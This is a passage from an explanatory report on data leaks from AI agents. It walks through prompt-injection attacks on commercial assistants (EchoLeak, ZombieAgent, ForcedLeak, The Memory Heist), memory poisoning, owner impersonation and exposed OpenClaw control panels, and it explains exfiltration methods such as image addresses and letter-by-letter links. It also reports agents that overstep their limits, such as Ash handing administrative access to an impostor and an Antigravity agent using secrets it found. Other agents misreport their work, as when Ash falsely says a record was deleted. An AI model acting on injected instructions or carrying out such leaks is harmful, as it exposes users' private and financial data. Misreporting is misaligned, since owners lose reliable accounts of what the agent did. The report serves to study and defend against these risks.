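The two agents that gave away emails in these cases ran on Kimi K2.5, but the Claude agents also listed, moved and disclosed files at the request of people who were not their owner. When Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, it revealed the owner's private email address. The researchers did not put the same requests to every agent, so the experiment does not show which model is safer.

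### Why filtering by topic fails

Jarvis's refusal depended on the wording of the request. Unlike a request for a Social Security number, a request for an email about shoes does not mention sensitive information. The harm depended on the email's contents and recipient, which were not apparent from its topic. Models in the simulated bank showed a similar weakness when they withheld a password but gave the attacker an account balance.

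Checking the agent's answers instead of the requests would help protect some data, such as Social Security numbers, which software can recognise by their format and remove. But medical details have no fixed format, and a list of 124 subject lines may show which bank, clinic and lawyer someone deals with even if it contains no secret. A filter strict enough to block all of this would also stop the owner from getting a Social Security number out of an old email to complete a tax form.

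An email can be appropriate to show to its owner but not to a stranger, so the agent system has to account for who is asking. The confidentiality rule from information-flow control does this, and it would have blocked both disclosures, whatever the topic, because the researcher had no right to read either mailbox.

That rule works only if the system can identify who is asking. Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else. OpenClaw identifies the owner only through text in the model's context, which the model cannot verify. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent.

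One researcher exploited this by changing their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID did not match and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access. The researchers suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's instructions. It would be safer for the harness to check the ID before a message reaches the model, because a persuasive message cannot change the result of that check.

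### Requests the agents refused

Shapira and colleagues also document five cases in which an attack failed or an agent recognised a suspicious request.

In one test, a researcher tried to make an agent publish a fake system announcement containing encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. The agent decoded the text, recognised the exfiltration attempt and refused. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image or added fake administrator tags. In another test, an agent would not forge the sender's address on an email, even after several assurances that this was a harmless exercise.

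Jarvis, which had disclosed the bank account number, refused to alter it in the stored email. The researcher claimed that the number was wrong and pointed out that Jarvis could technically correct it because it shared storage with the mail server. Jarvis replied that it would use only the mail server's normal interface. It was more careful about changing data than about revealing it, although a disclosure is harder to undo.

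The agents Doug and Mira received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to cooperate. But they checked the claim by asking through the owner's Discord account. In a real takeover, the impostor would have controlled that account, and the check would have failed.

In the last case, the same researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused but Mira complied. When the two agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests resembled social engineering, and Mira said it would stop complying with them.

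The agents mostly refused requests that looked like attacks and granted those that looked like office work, so a patient attacker would disguise an attack as office work.

The documented cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the researchers set out to show that serious failures can happen and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents also had far more freedom than most commercial products, and strangers could talk to them directly. A typical finance assistant takes messages only from its customer, so a stranger has to reach it through something it reads.

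### Flaws in commercial assistants

Security researchers have shown that strangers could make several widely used assistants leak users' data. The table lists the flaws in order of publication, with each company's response.

| Flaw and product | Data in reach | What the user had to do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Mail, files, chats and anything else in Copilot's context | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Microsoft finished a patch in May 2025 |
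| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Customers' contact details, sales data, internal messages | Ask the agent to process a new enquiry | Agents can no longer send output to untrusted addresses |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Connected mail and files, chat history, memories | Ask about mail, or share a file | OpenAI fixed it in December 2025 |
| ShareLeak, Microsoft Copilot Studio | Customer data | Nothing, because the attacker's form entry triggered the agent | Microsoft issued a patch in January 2026, reportedly incomplete |
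| PipeLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Details of potential customers | Let the agent process a form entry | By default, a person must confirm emails |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Mail, calendar, files, security codes | Click a link | Microsoft fixed it by June 2026 |
| The Memory Heist, Claude | Name, employer, home town | Have Claude open the attacker's page | Claude no longer follows links it finds on pages it has fetched |

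*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with an email to an employee of the target company and got past several safeguards. Microsoft's filter for injections missed the email because the email's instructions seemed to address the human reader and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed those written in a less common format. The researchers had Copilot insert an image instead of a link, so the browser contacted the image's address without a click.

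Copilot's web page also had a content security policy, a safeguard the unnamed bank lacked. The policy let the page load images only from listed sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The researchers used that service to send the data to their own server.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click", but Copilot still had to retrieve the email. It does so only when an email seems relevant to a question, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on topics employees often ask about, such as leave. They also included an instruction never to mention the email, which kept it out of the sources Copilot listed.

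Microsoft told the researchers that no customers had been affected. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they reported the flaw in January 2025, about four months before the patch. Ravia states that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, but the researchers' own Q&A page, Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, says organisations could stop Copilot from reading external emails. This would have removed the untrusted input the attack relied on, but Copilot could then no longer help with mail from customers or suppliers.

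SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis described in June 2026, exposed much of the same data through a link that passed instructions to Copilot's search. Two older kinds of web flaw then let the data out, according to Varonis's article, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance. Varonis considered SearchLeak critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, a medium rating, because the victim had to click the link, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026).

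At the unnamed bank, a one-time code was the last thing protecting the customer's money from an attacker. If a bank emails such codes, an attacker who can make an assistant search the customer's mailbox may be able to get past that protection too.

### Company agents that read public forms

Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce let companies build agents, for example to answer customers or sort sales enquiries. The data at risk often belong to these companies' customers, who cannot control an agent's permissions and may not know it exists.

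Noma, a security firm, demonstrated ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, by placing an injection in the description field of a public enquiry form. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, the agent followed both the employee's request and the attacker's (The Hacker News, 2025). It sent the data out in the address of an image, as Ramp's spreadsheet assistant did. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* lists customers' contact details, sales data and internal communications among the data at risk.

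Salesforce had restricted outgoing requests to a list of trusted sites, but one site's domain had expired and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. A fixed list protects data only while the company controls every site on it. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, reports that Salesforce then prevented its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

PipeLeak began with the same type of form but sent the data out by email, a channel the earlier fix had left open. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found this flaw and a similar one, ShareLeak, in which an entry in a SharePoint form made a Copilot Studio agent email customer data to an attacker. Claw Times reports that Salesforce now requires a person to confirm agents' emails by default. It also reports that Capsule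 told Microsoft about ShareLeak on 24 November 2025 and that Microsoft issued a patch 52 days later, which did not fully prevent exfiltration.

Sharbat's *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (2025) describes the security firm Zenity's test of a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built. The researchers emailed the agent a prompt injection, and it replied with customer data. In an independent commentary, *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), Office 365 for IT Pros says it is generally suspicious of overhyped security reports but calls this one sobering.

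Some of these agents disclose data because their builders gave them too much access, which a patch to the platform cannot correct. Tenable, another security firm, built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and got it to reveal several customers' records, including credit-card details. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* notes that the customers were invented and identifies overly broad permissions as a cause. An agent with access only to the records of the customer it was talking to could not have revealed anyone else's.

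### Data sent one letter at a time

OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to stop their assistants from putting private data into web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address only in the exact form it had received. Claude could open only addresses the user had typed, a search had returned, or a page it had already fetched contained. Neither assistant could add a customer's name to the end of an attacker's address.

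The ZombieAgent attack got around OpenAI's rule by supplying a separate address for each letter and digit. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, written by the researchers who found the attack, describes an email that instructed ChatGPT to find sensitive information and open the addresses that spelled it out, in order. The attacker could then read the information from the log of the server at those addresses. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser showed no sign of them.

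An agent can leak a nine-digit Social Security number in nine requests, each to an address that stands for one digit. No single address contains private data, so a filter that checks them one at a time finds nothing suspicious. The agent's choice of addresses reveals the number, and each choice among 36 letters and digits can carry log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits. An agent that emails an outsider only when a balance exceeds a threshold leaks data in the same way, but more slowly. Preventing this requires a rule based on whether private data influenced the choice of address.

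The same method might also get around OpenAI's later safeguard, the index of public pages. An address that stands for the letter "k" contains nothing private, so an attacker could publish it in advance and wait for it to be indexed.

Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 and says OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later, but does not describe the change. It reports a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but not the number of attempts. ShadowLeak, Radware's earlier attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, also used hidden text in an email, and OpenAI patched that flaw in early August. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, states that thefts had already occurred, but Radware describes only its own demonstrations.

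Ayush Paul's *The Memory Heist*, published in July 2026, exploited the third kind of address that Claude could open. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that Paul built a website whose pages linked to one another letter by letter. The site told Claude to identify its user by following the links that spelled the user's name. The server showed this version only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, and showed everyone else an ordinary coffee shop's home page.

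Paul obtained his own name, employer and home town. The town was not in Claude's stored information, according to *The AI Is Now an Attack Surface* (2026), an article by the security software vendor White Cloud Security. Claude inferred that it was Charlotte from the name of a hackathon, Queen City Hacks, because "Queen City" is a nickname for Charlotte. A filter that searches outgoing text for stored personal data would miss this kind of inference. Information-flow control would still treat the town as private, because it labels an answer based on everything the model read.

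The user had to give Claude the page's address or ask a question that led Claude to it. Paul suggested that an attacker could push such a page up the search results for a news topic, but did not test this. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

### What persistent memory adds

Memory lets an attacker reach more than what the agent reads or can otherwise retrieve during the current session, so a fact that someone mentioned months ago can leak during an unrelated task. In Paul's demonstration, nobody typed a name or an employer into the coffee shop's site. The same method could have revealed a debt if Claude had remembered one, although Paul did not test financial data.

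Memory can also preserve an attacker's instructions. In one version of ZombieAgent, the user shared a malicious file with ChatGPT once, and ChatGPT saved two rules from it. Under the first, whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions. Under the second, it was to save any sensitive information the user shared. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering the user, even in new chats.

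OpenAI had anticipated part of this attack. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail. The stored rule needed no web address because the email supplied the addresses. Radware also showed that a planted memory can do harm even when no data leave. It altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

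Instructions that persist in an agent's memory weaken safeguards that apply to one session at a time, such as Meta's Rule of Two. An agent could read a stranger's file in one session and a bank statement in another, without combining all three risky abilities in either. A note in its memory could carry the stranger's instruction from the first session to the second. In the earlier path count, memory would be both a fourth private source and a fourth untrusted input, raising the number of paths from 45 to 80 (4 × 4 × 5).

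PulseAugur's *Trojan Hippo attack weaponizes LLM agent memory for data exfiltration*, a machine-written summary of a research paper, describes an attack in which a planted instruction stays dormant until the user discusses a subject such as finances or health. A user who watched the agent just after opening a suspicious file would therefore see nothing unusual. The summary reports high success rates against models from OpenAI and Google, even after many harmless sessions.

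In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On one of them, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Another allowed it to send emails without permission. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being asked. Anyone who inspected Ash's memory would have found only the link, not the harmful text.

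When several people share an agent, a memory planted by one user can affect how the agent handles another user's requests. In tests described by Princeton University, a malicious user planted a fake system message in the memory of an agent that handles cryptocurrency. When a different user later made a normal request, the agent carried it out incorrectly.

Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* reports that Claude has been much harder to attack since Opus 4.6, but that an image containing a puzzle still made Opus 4.7 save false memories. An attacker needs to succeed only once, because a false memory can affect every later session until someone removes it. *When the AI Forgets What It Knows*, by jcmunera, reports that a memory Cisco's researchers planted in Claude Code survived across projects, sessions and restarts. Anthropic has since fixed that flaw.

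Asking an agent to forget something does not reliably remove it. The agent Ash deleted people's names from its memory files and told one researcher that the record was gone, but the names were still in the context of the current conversation. On another occasion, Ash reset its email program to get rid of a secret and reported success. Its owner found the email containing the secret still in the mailbox on Proton's server. Someone who wants an agent to forget a bank balance therefore has to check the saved memories, the chat history and the original email separately.

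## Misconfigured agents in internet scans and incident reports

An outsider who can open an agent's control panel can give it orders directly, as its owner does, without having to trick the model with hidden text. In January 2026, security researchers began to find such panels on the public internet. They belonged to OpenClaw, a newly popular agent that people install on their own computers. Within two months, published counts of exposed installations ranged from about 21,000 to almost 500,000.

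### How OpenClaw's panel became reachable

OpenClaw's control panel opens in a web browser, and who can reach it depends first on the address where the program listens for connections. If it listens at 127.0.0.1, which always means "this computer", only programs on the same machine can connect. If it listens at 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections through every network the machine belongs to. A home router usually blocks outside connections, so this setting mainly exposes the panel to other devices in the house. A rented cloud server often has its own public address, so the same setting can expose the panel to the whole internet.

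Researchers disagree about whether OpenClaw accepts connections from other machines by default. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, which sells data from its internet scans, states that the program listens locally. It says OpenClaw's documentation advises owners who want remote access to use an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires them to sign in to the machine first. But SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, found that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces "out of the box", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Techzine gives the default address as 0.0.0.0. Both companies could be right about different installations, since a ready-made version for a cloud server may have different settings from a copy installed on a laptop.

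Owners could also open the panel to strangers by placing it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program, often on the same computer. Early versions of OpenClaw could admit connections from their own computer without a token, on the assumption that only the owner could make them. A proxy on that computer makes strangers' requests arrive as local connections, which gives them the owner's rights and makes the proxy a confused deputy. Requiring a token for every connection, wherever it seems to come from, avoids the problem.

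Both settings matter more because the machine holds valuable data. The Cloud Security Alliance found that OpenClaw kept its credentials in unencrypted files. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* adds that the software stores its configuration and interaction history on the same machine.

### What an outsider could obtain

MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a case dated 25 January in which a security researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw panels. MITRE classes the result as credential access and execution, meaning that a visitor could obtain secrets and run commands on the owner's computer. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), a scan by the security firm Hunt.io, notes that the panels store API credentials for several AI services, which a thief could use to run up the owner's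 bills.

The interaction history may be more useful to someone interested in the owner's finances. If the owner once asked the agent about a mortgage or a tax bill, the history may still contain the figures. CrowdStrike warns that an exposed installation can take malicious instructions directly, so a visitor could also ask the agent for information that isn't in the history. For example, if the agent can read the owner's mail, the visitor could tell it to find the latest bank statement.

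According to SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the attacker "inherits whatever access the agent already has", so a stored bank password would give away more than a read-only token. SecurityScorecard also expects some attackers to ignore the data and use the computers running the agents to mine cryptocurrency or attack others.

Censys and SecurityScorecard counted installations, not the accounts connected to them, so their totals do not show how many exposed agents could reach a bank account or a mailbox.

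### Why the counts differ

The companies used different methods. Censys searched a single day of its data. The security firm Bitsight counted every installation it observed over 13 days, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard ran an ongoing scan and updated its total every 15 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports an early total from that scan, and Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* reports a later one.

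| Period in 2026 | Reported by | Exposed installations | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Pages with either of two titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | More than 30,000 | Everything observed in the period |
| About 9 February | Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | An early total from SecurityScorecard's scan |
| By 12 February | Constantinescu | More than 135,000 | A later total from SecurityScorecard's scan |

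Part of the increase was real. Censys saw the number of installations grow from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and SecurityScorecard attributes the rise in its figures to new users. But Constantinescu describes the jump to 135,000 as sharp compared with counts reported on the same day, and it is unlikely that so many people installed the software at once. A scan that is still running also finds more installations as it covers more of the internet.

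A count taken over more days can include the same installation more than once. If a home connection gets a new address every day, a company that counts by address could record one agent 13 times in 13 days. Counting addresses instead of installations also changes the total for a single day. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations on 28,663 addresses, about 1.4 per address, so counting addresses would have made its total 29% lower.

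The method also undercounts installations in other ways. Censys searched for the page titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", which used the project's two earlier names. The project became OpenClaw at the end of that week, so the search would have missed any panel that already carried the new name. Censys also notes that many owners reportedly reach their agents through Cloudflare Tunnels, which avoid exposing the panel directly, and that nobody has published a reliable count of these installations. At least 30% of the installations Censys found were on Alibaba's cloud, but it warns that this share may reflect what its scanners can detect.

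By late March the counts were even further apart. Claw Times reports that Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks checked Censys's data during an interview at the RSAC security conference and found almost 500,000 installations, up from 230,000 a week earlier. But Censys reportedly confirmed only 63,070 live installations for 31 March by checking how the software responded.

If it was reported accurately, the lower number is the better estimate of how many agents were running, because a plain search can also match copies, decoys and pages that only resemble the panel. Exposure had not necessarily halved since the February total of 135,000, because a different company produced that total with a different method. The newer count could be lower even if exposure had not changed.

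### Reachable, unprotected, vulnerable and breached

Most of the 21,639 panels that Censys found required a token to view anything or send a command. Censys does not say how many lacked this protection, so 21,639 is an upper limit on the number of unprotected panels in its data, and the actual number is probably much lower.

A token offers less protection if a software flaw lets an attacker bypass it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 12,812 of the 40,214 installations in SecurityScorecard's early total (32%) were open to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run programs on them from another computer. The same article reports that 63% of deployments were vulnerable, which must use a wider definition or a different total. SecurityScorecard's own article gives a third figure, 35.4%.

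If the 35.4% is the latest of these figures, the share could have fallen even if nobody fixed a vulnerable installation. Suppose 63 of 100 installations are vulnerable and 78 new ones with current software come online. The vulnerable share drops to 63 out of 178, or about 35%, but the same 63 owners are still at risk.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the known serious flaws with version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January. Techzine reports that most of the installations in SecurityScorecard's data were still running older versions. Scanners usually infer a weakness from the version number, since testing it would mean breaking in. But an old version is not always open to attack from the internet. For example, one of the fixed flaws was in OpenClaw's Mac app, so it would not endanger a cloud server running Linux.

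There is much less evidence of actual breaches. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 exposed installations (1.4%) to earlier breach activity, and SiliconANGLE takes this as a sign that attackers had already compromised some of the environments. Exposed agents in places with a history of break-ins are a concern, but the link does not show that anyone got in through an agent, because an intruder may have broken into a company months before an employee there installed OpenClaw. To prove that someone did, an investigator would need records from the machine or stolen data that could only have come from it.

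### A coding agent without its configuration file

An internet scan can find an agent that strangers can reach, but not one that reads too much on its own computer. TechRadar described such an agent on 22 November 2026 in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026). According to the article, an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then collected all the variables on the PC, presumably its environment variables, and leaked live passwords.

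The article also describes an assistant that admitted leaking passwords and tokens for a live human-resources system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. Udinmwen attributes the repetition to agents' lack of institutional memory. An agent that starts each session afresh does not remember warnings from earlier ones.

The account probably came from NordLayer, a security company. TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer's name and with AI Scout, a product that shows employers which AI tools and agents their staff use and what staff type into them. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) had presented that product five weeks earlier. If NordLayer is the source, it had a commercial reason to publicise the case, since a company worried about what its agents read is a likely customer. The assistant's confession is weak evidence, because a model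 can give a fluent but wrong description of what it did. Logs of the files it opened and the messages it sent would be better evidence.

The behaviour is plausible. An agent in the experiments with ordinary errors exposed an API key in much the same way. In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that the agent read a file of secrets, printed the access tokens for some Telegram bots and used them to contact Telegram. It then tried to send messages to several chats. This is one person's account, but it goes further than the TechRadar case because the agent used the credentials as well as reading them.

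Agents can often reach live passwords. *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) explains that developers commonly keep a program's settings, including its credentials, in a file called .env. Ideally these would be test credentials that don't give access to anything important, but smaller services may not offer a test version, so developers use the real ones.

"Leaked" can mean anything from printing a password in a chat window to sending it to a stranger. Even a password sent only to the AI service may not be safe. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a test in which the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. The prompts contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials that alerted Dragos when someone used them. Third parties opened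 the addresses and tried the credentials for Amazon's cloud. Dragos reports evidence of break-ins at providers, and evidence that companies that run models for others accessed prompts without authorisation. The summary does not give the share of secrets that outsiders used, so it shows that the risk exists but not how large it is for any one password.

### Credentials and images in public files

Researchers can also search public code for secrets that agents or their owners have left there. This gives better evidence than scanning control panels, because the researcher can read the secret itself.

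Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs most commands. If the user chooses "don't ask again", it saves the approval as a rule in a settings file. *AI 寫程式的代理人把密碼 commit 進 repo？* (toolpotion, 2026) explains that the saved rule can be the complete command. If the command included a database password, the file then contains that password in plain text. The file should stay on the user's computer, and Claude Code sets Git, the program developers use to track and share code, to ignore it. That setting applies only to that computer, so it does not protect a copy of the project on another machine, or a file that someone shared before the setting existed.

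The security firm Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret, and more than a third of those could give direct access to a database. When Apiiro also counted older versions of projects, shared settings and saved chats with agents, it found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public projects, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes the 1,122 as secrets, not files. Gitleaks, a common tool for finding secrets in code, flagged only 564 of the 1,122 files, so a developer who ran it and got no warning could easily have concluded that the project was clean.

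Setup instructions can cause the same problem. Some quick-start guides for MCP, the standard that connects agents to outside services, told developers to paste credentials straight into configuration files. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, searched public MCP configuration files and found 24,008 secrets. It confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) still worked. Outsiders could have used those secrets, whereas counts of reachable panels don't establish that outsiders could have used the panels.

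Agents have published images as well as passwords. The security firm Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub projects. They included billing records, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). The images came from code reviews in which developers used AI. Ticong (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub*, attributes the exposure to agents that used public workarounds to share screenshots. A filter that looks for passwords in text would not have stopped an agent from uploading an image of a customer's bill.

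### Open databases and tool servers

The security of a carefully configured agent still depends on the services it connects to. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write posts for one another, opened in late January 2026, and many of its members were OpenClaw agents. According to Curity, a company that sells access-control software, a misconfigured database behind the site exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API keys.

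These keys probably identified agents to Moltbook and did not give access to their owners' bank accounts, but they could still have put financial data at risk. Someone with an agent's key might have been able to post in its name, and other agents read those posts. An attacker could then have exposed many agents at once to a prompt injection, including some with access to their owners' mail. Curity's summary does not report that anyone did this.

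A fault in a tool server, the program that connects an agent to a service, can expose one customer's data to another. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents kept by Oso, another seller of access-control software, includes a bug in the server that connects agents to Asana's project-management software. The bug let users from one organisation see projects, tasks and teams that belonged to others. Asana took the server offline, fixed the code, told the affected customers and gave them access to its logs. Oso lists no confirmed exploitation of the bug.

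Asana's customers are better off than the owners of exposed OpenClaw panels because they can check the logs to see whether an outsider requested their data. An internet scan shows only that an outsider could have tried.

### How much blame falls on defaults

The split of blame between OpenClaw's owners and its developers depends partly on the disputed default. If the panel listened only locally by default, as Censys says, someone had to change a setting or add a proxy before strangers could reach it, and the documentation recommended a safer way. If it listened on all interfaces, an owner could expose it simply by installing it normally on a cloud server. Testing a fresh copy of each January version would settle the dispute. The proxy problem was more clearly a design fault, because owners had no obvious reason to expect common web software to make every visitor look local.

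Developers and owners share responsibility for outdated installations. The developers had released the fixes by 29 January, and people who run their own software are responsible for updating it. But according to Claw Times, OpenClaw has no central way to update many installations at once, so each owner had to learn about the flaws and install the fixes. Many had installed OpenClaw only days earlier and would not have known that such software needs the same upkeep as a public website.

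Claude Code's default deserves most of the blame. A user who clicks "don't ask again" is granting permission and would not expect the click to save a password. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) described the mechanism in April, about six months before the reports of Apiiro's count, and said the agent was working exactly as designed. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 'Don't Ask Again' Leaked 1,122 Secrets*, notes that Anthropic has rebutted Apiiro's finding. Users play a part because they put the passwords into the commands and published the projects. But the file was supposed to stay private, so the safeguard had failed or been absent for all 104,185 public copies, even though only about one in 93 contained a secret. Removing passwords before saving a command would protect all these users without requiring them to know about the file.

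Customers of Moltbook and Asana had no setting that could have prevented the exposure, and could have avoided it only by not connecting an agent. People whose details an exposed agent holds because they once wrote to its owner had no such setting either.

Closing the panel to the internet removes an installation from the scanners' totals, but the agent keeps its permissions and is still vulnerable to prompt injection.

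## What banks have reported about agents in customer accounts

Banks can look for agents in their own sign-in records, whereas an internet scan cannot show which agents have reached a bank account. In October 2026, several large American banks and brokers began to describe agents that used their customers' logins. Some spoke publicly, but the most serious claims came from unnamed sources.

### The Axios report

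Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 22 October, that major US banks were detecting unauthorised outside agents in customer accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent a username and password. The access was unauthorised because most banks require customers to sign in themselves. In other cases, agents phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

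Mills made the same distinction in an interview for CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), saying that "a lot of cases" would just be customers handing over their login. Most of the reported access therefore breached the bank's terms but was not a break-in.

The evidence is thin. Mills cites people familiar with the matter and unnamed executives, one of whom said the industry had grave concerns. Mills names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, but writes only that "some" banks knew of unauthorised access. The article doesn't give the number of accounts or describe any stolen data or lost money. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). CBS News based its story on the Axios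 report, so the story is not independent confirmation.

Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although Mills's sources said the bank had begun to block outside agents. Both statements could be true if the bank acted as a precaution, or if it doesn't call an agent "rogue" when a customer gave it access.

The claim that agents exceeded their instructions is the hardest to assess. A bank sees which pages an agent opens and which transfers it requests, but not the conversation in which the customer gave it instructions. Mills also reports that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. A bank could learn of a mistake from a customer's complaint, but the customer may misremember an instruction or regret it. Even if an agent did something unwanted, it might have misread the request or followed a prompt injection. The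 article does not give enough detail to distinguish between these explanations.

The only published figures come from Charles Schwab, a broker that held $13.3 trillion in client assets at the end of September. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that a particular AI agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week, and that Schwab blocks it. He also said that few clients seem interested in giving agents their credentials (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

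Those attempts may come from even fewer customers. If an agent tried to check a customer's portfolio once a day, seven customers would produce 49 attempts a week. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, so its total would leave out any agent that passes for its customer. The figures suggest that recognised attempts were rare at Schwab seven weeks after Meta launched Muse, but they do not measure how many agents got into accounts there or elsewhere.

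### Why a bank cannot easily tell who is signing in

A bank cannot tell from a correct password whether the customer, software the customer chose, or a thief is signing in. Banks therefore also look at the device, the network and how someone uses the site, but an agent can make each of these signals ambiguous.

| Who is using the login | Device and network | Does the customer want the action? |
|---|---|---|
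| The customer | The customer's own | Yes |
| An agent on the customer's computer | The customer's own | Usually |
| An agent in a provider's cloud | The provider's | Usually |
| Either kind of agent, steered by an attacker | The same as without the attacker | No |
| A thief | Usually unfamiliar to the bank | No |

An agent that works in the customer's own browser can look like the customer to the bank. An agent that runs in the cloud, as Muse does, signs in from a machine the bank has not seen before, as a thief might. The bank may recognise a well-known provider's network, but it cannot tell from that whether the customer gave the agent permission or someone else gave it a stolen password.

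One-time codes do not solve this problem either, because an agent with access to a customer's email or text messages may be able to enter the code itself (Akoya, *Your customers' AI agents are coming*, 2026). Akoya sells data-sharing connections to banks, so it benefits if they worry about shared passwords, but the SearchLeak flaw in Copilot had already shown that an assistant with mailbox access can reach such codes.

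Blocking everything that looks automated would lock out many customers. Suppose a bank has 10 million sign-ins a day, of which 1,000 come from agents. A detector that catches 99% of agent sign-ins and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones would flag 990 agent sign-ins and about 10,000 human ones, so around 91% of the blocked sign-ins would come from genuine customers. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever agents are a small share of the traffic.

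Agents could instead identify themselves. Hong reports that Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing Poppy, a standard meant to show a company when a personal agent is acting for a customer. But an identified agent may still be following a stranger's instructions, and to a bank, an injected request to open last month's statement looks the same as the customer's own request.

A bank cannot see what an agent does with an account statement after reading it, so if a bank hasn't reported stolen data, that is only weak evidence that none was stolen.

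### How the banks responded

Most of the restrictions became public before the Axios report. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced his bank's position on an earnings call on 13 October, and Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, did the same in a television interview the next day. Citi had also stated its policy by 19 October, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting.

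| Firm | What it restricts | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents it detects using customers' credentials | Data sharing through open-banking providers; safer agent access in development |
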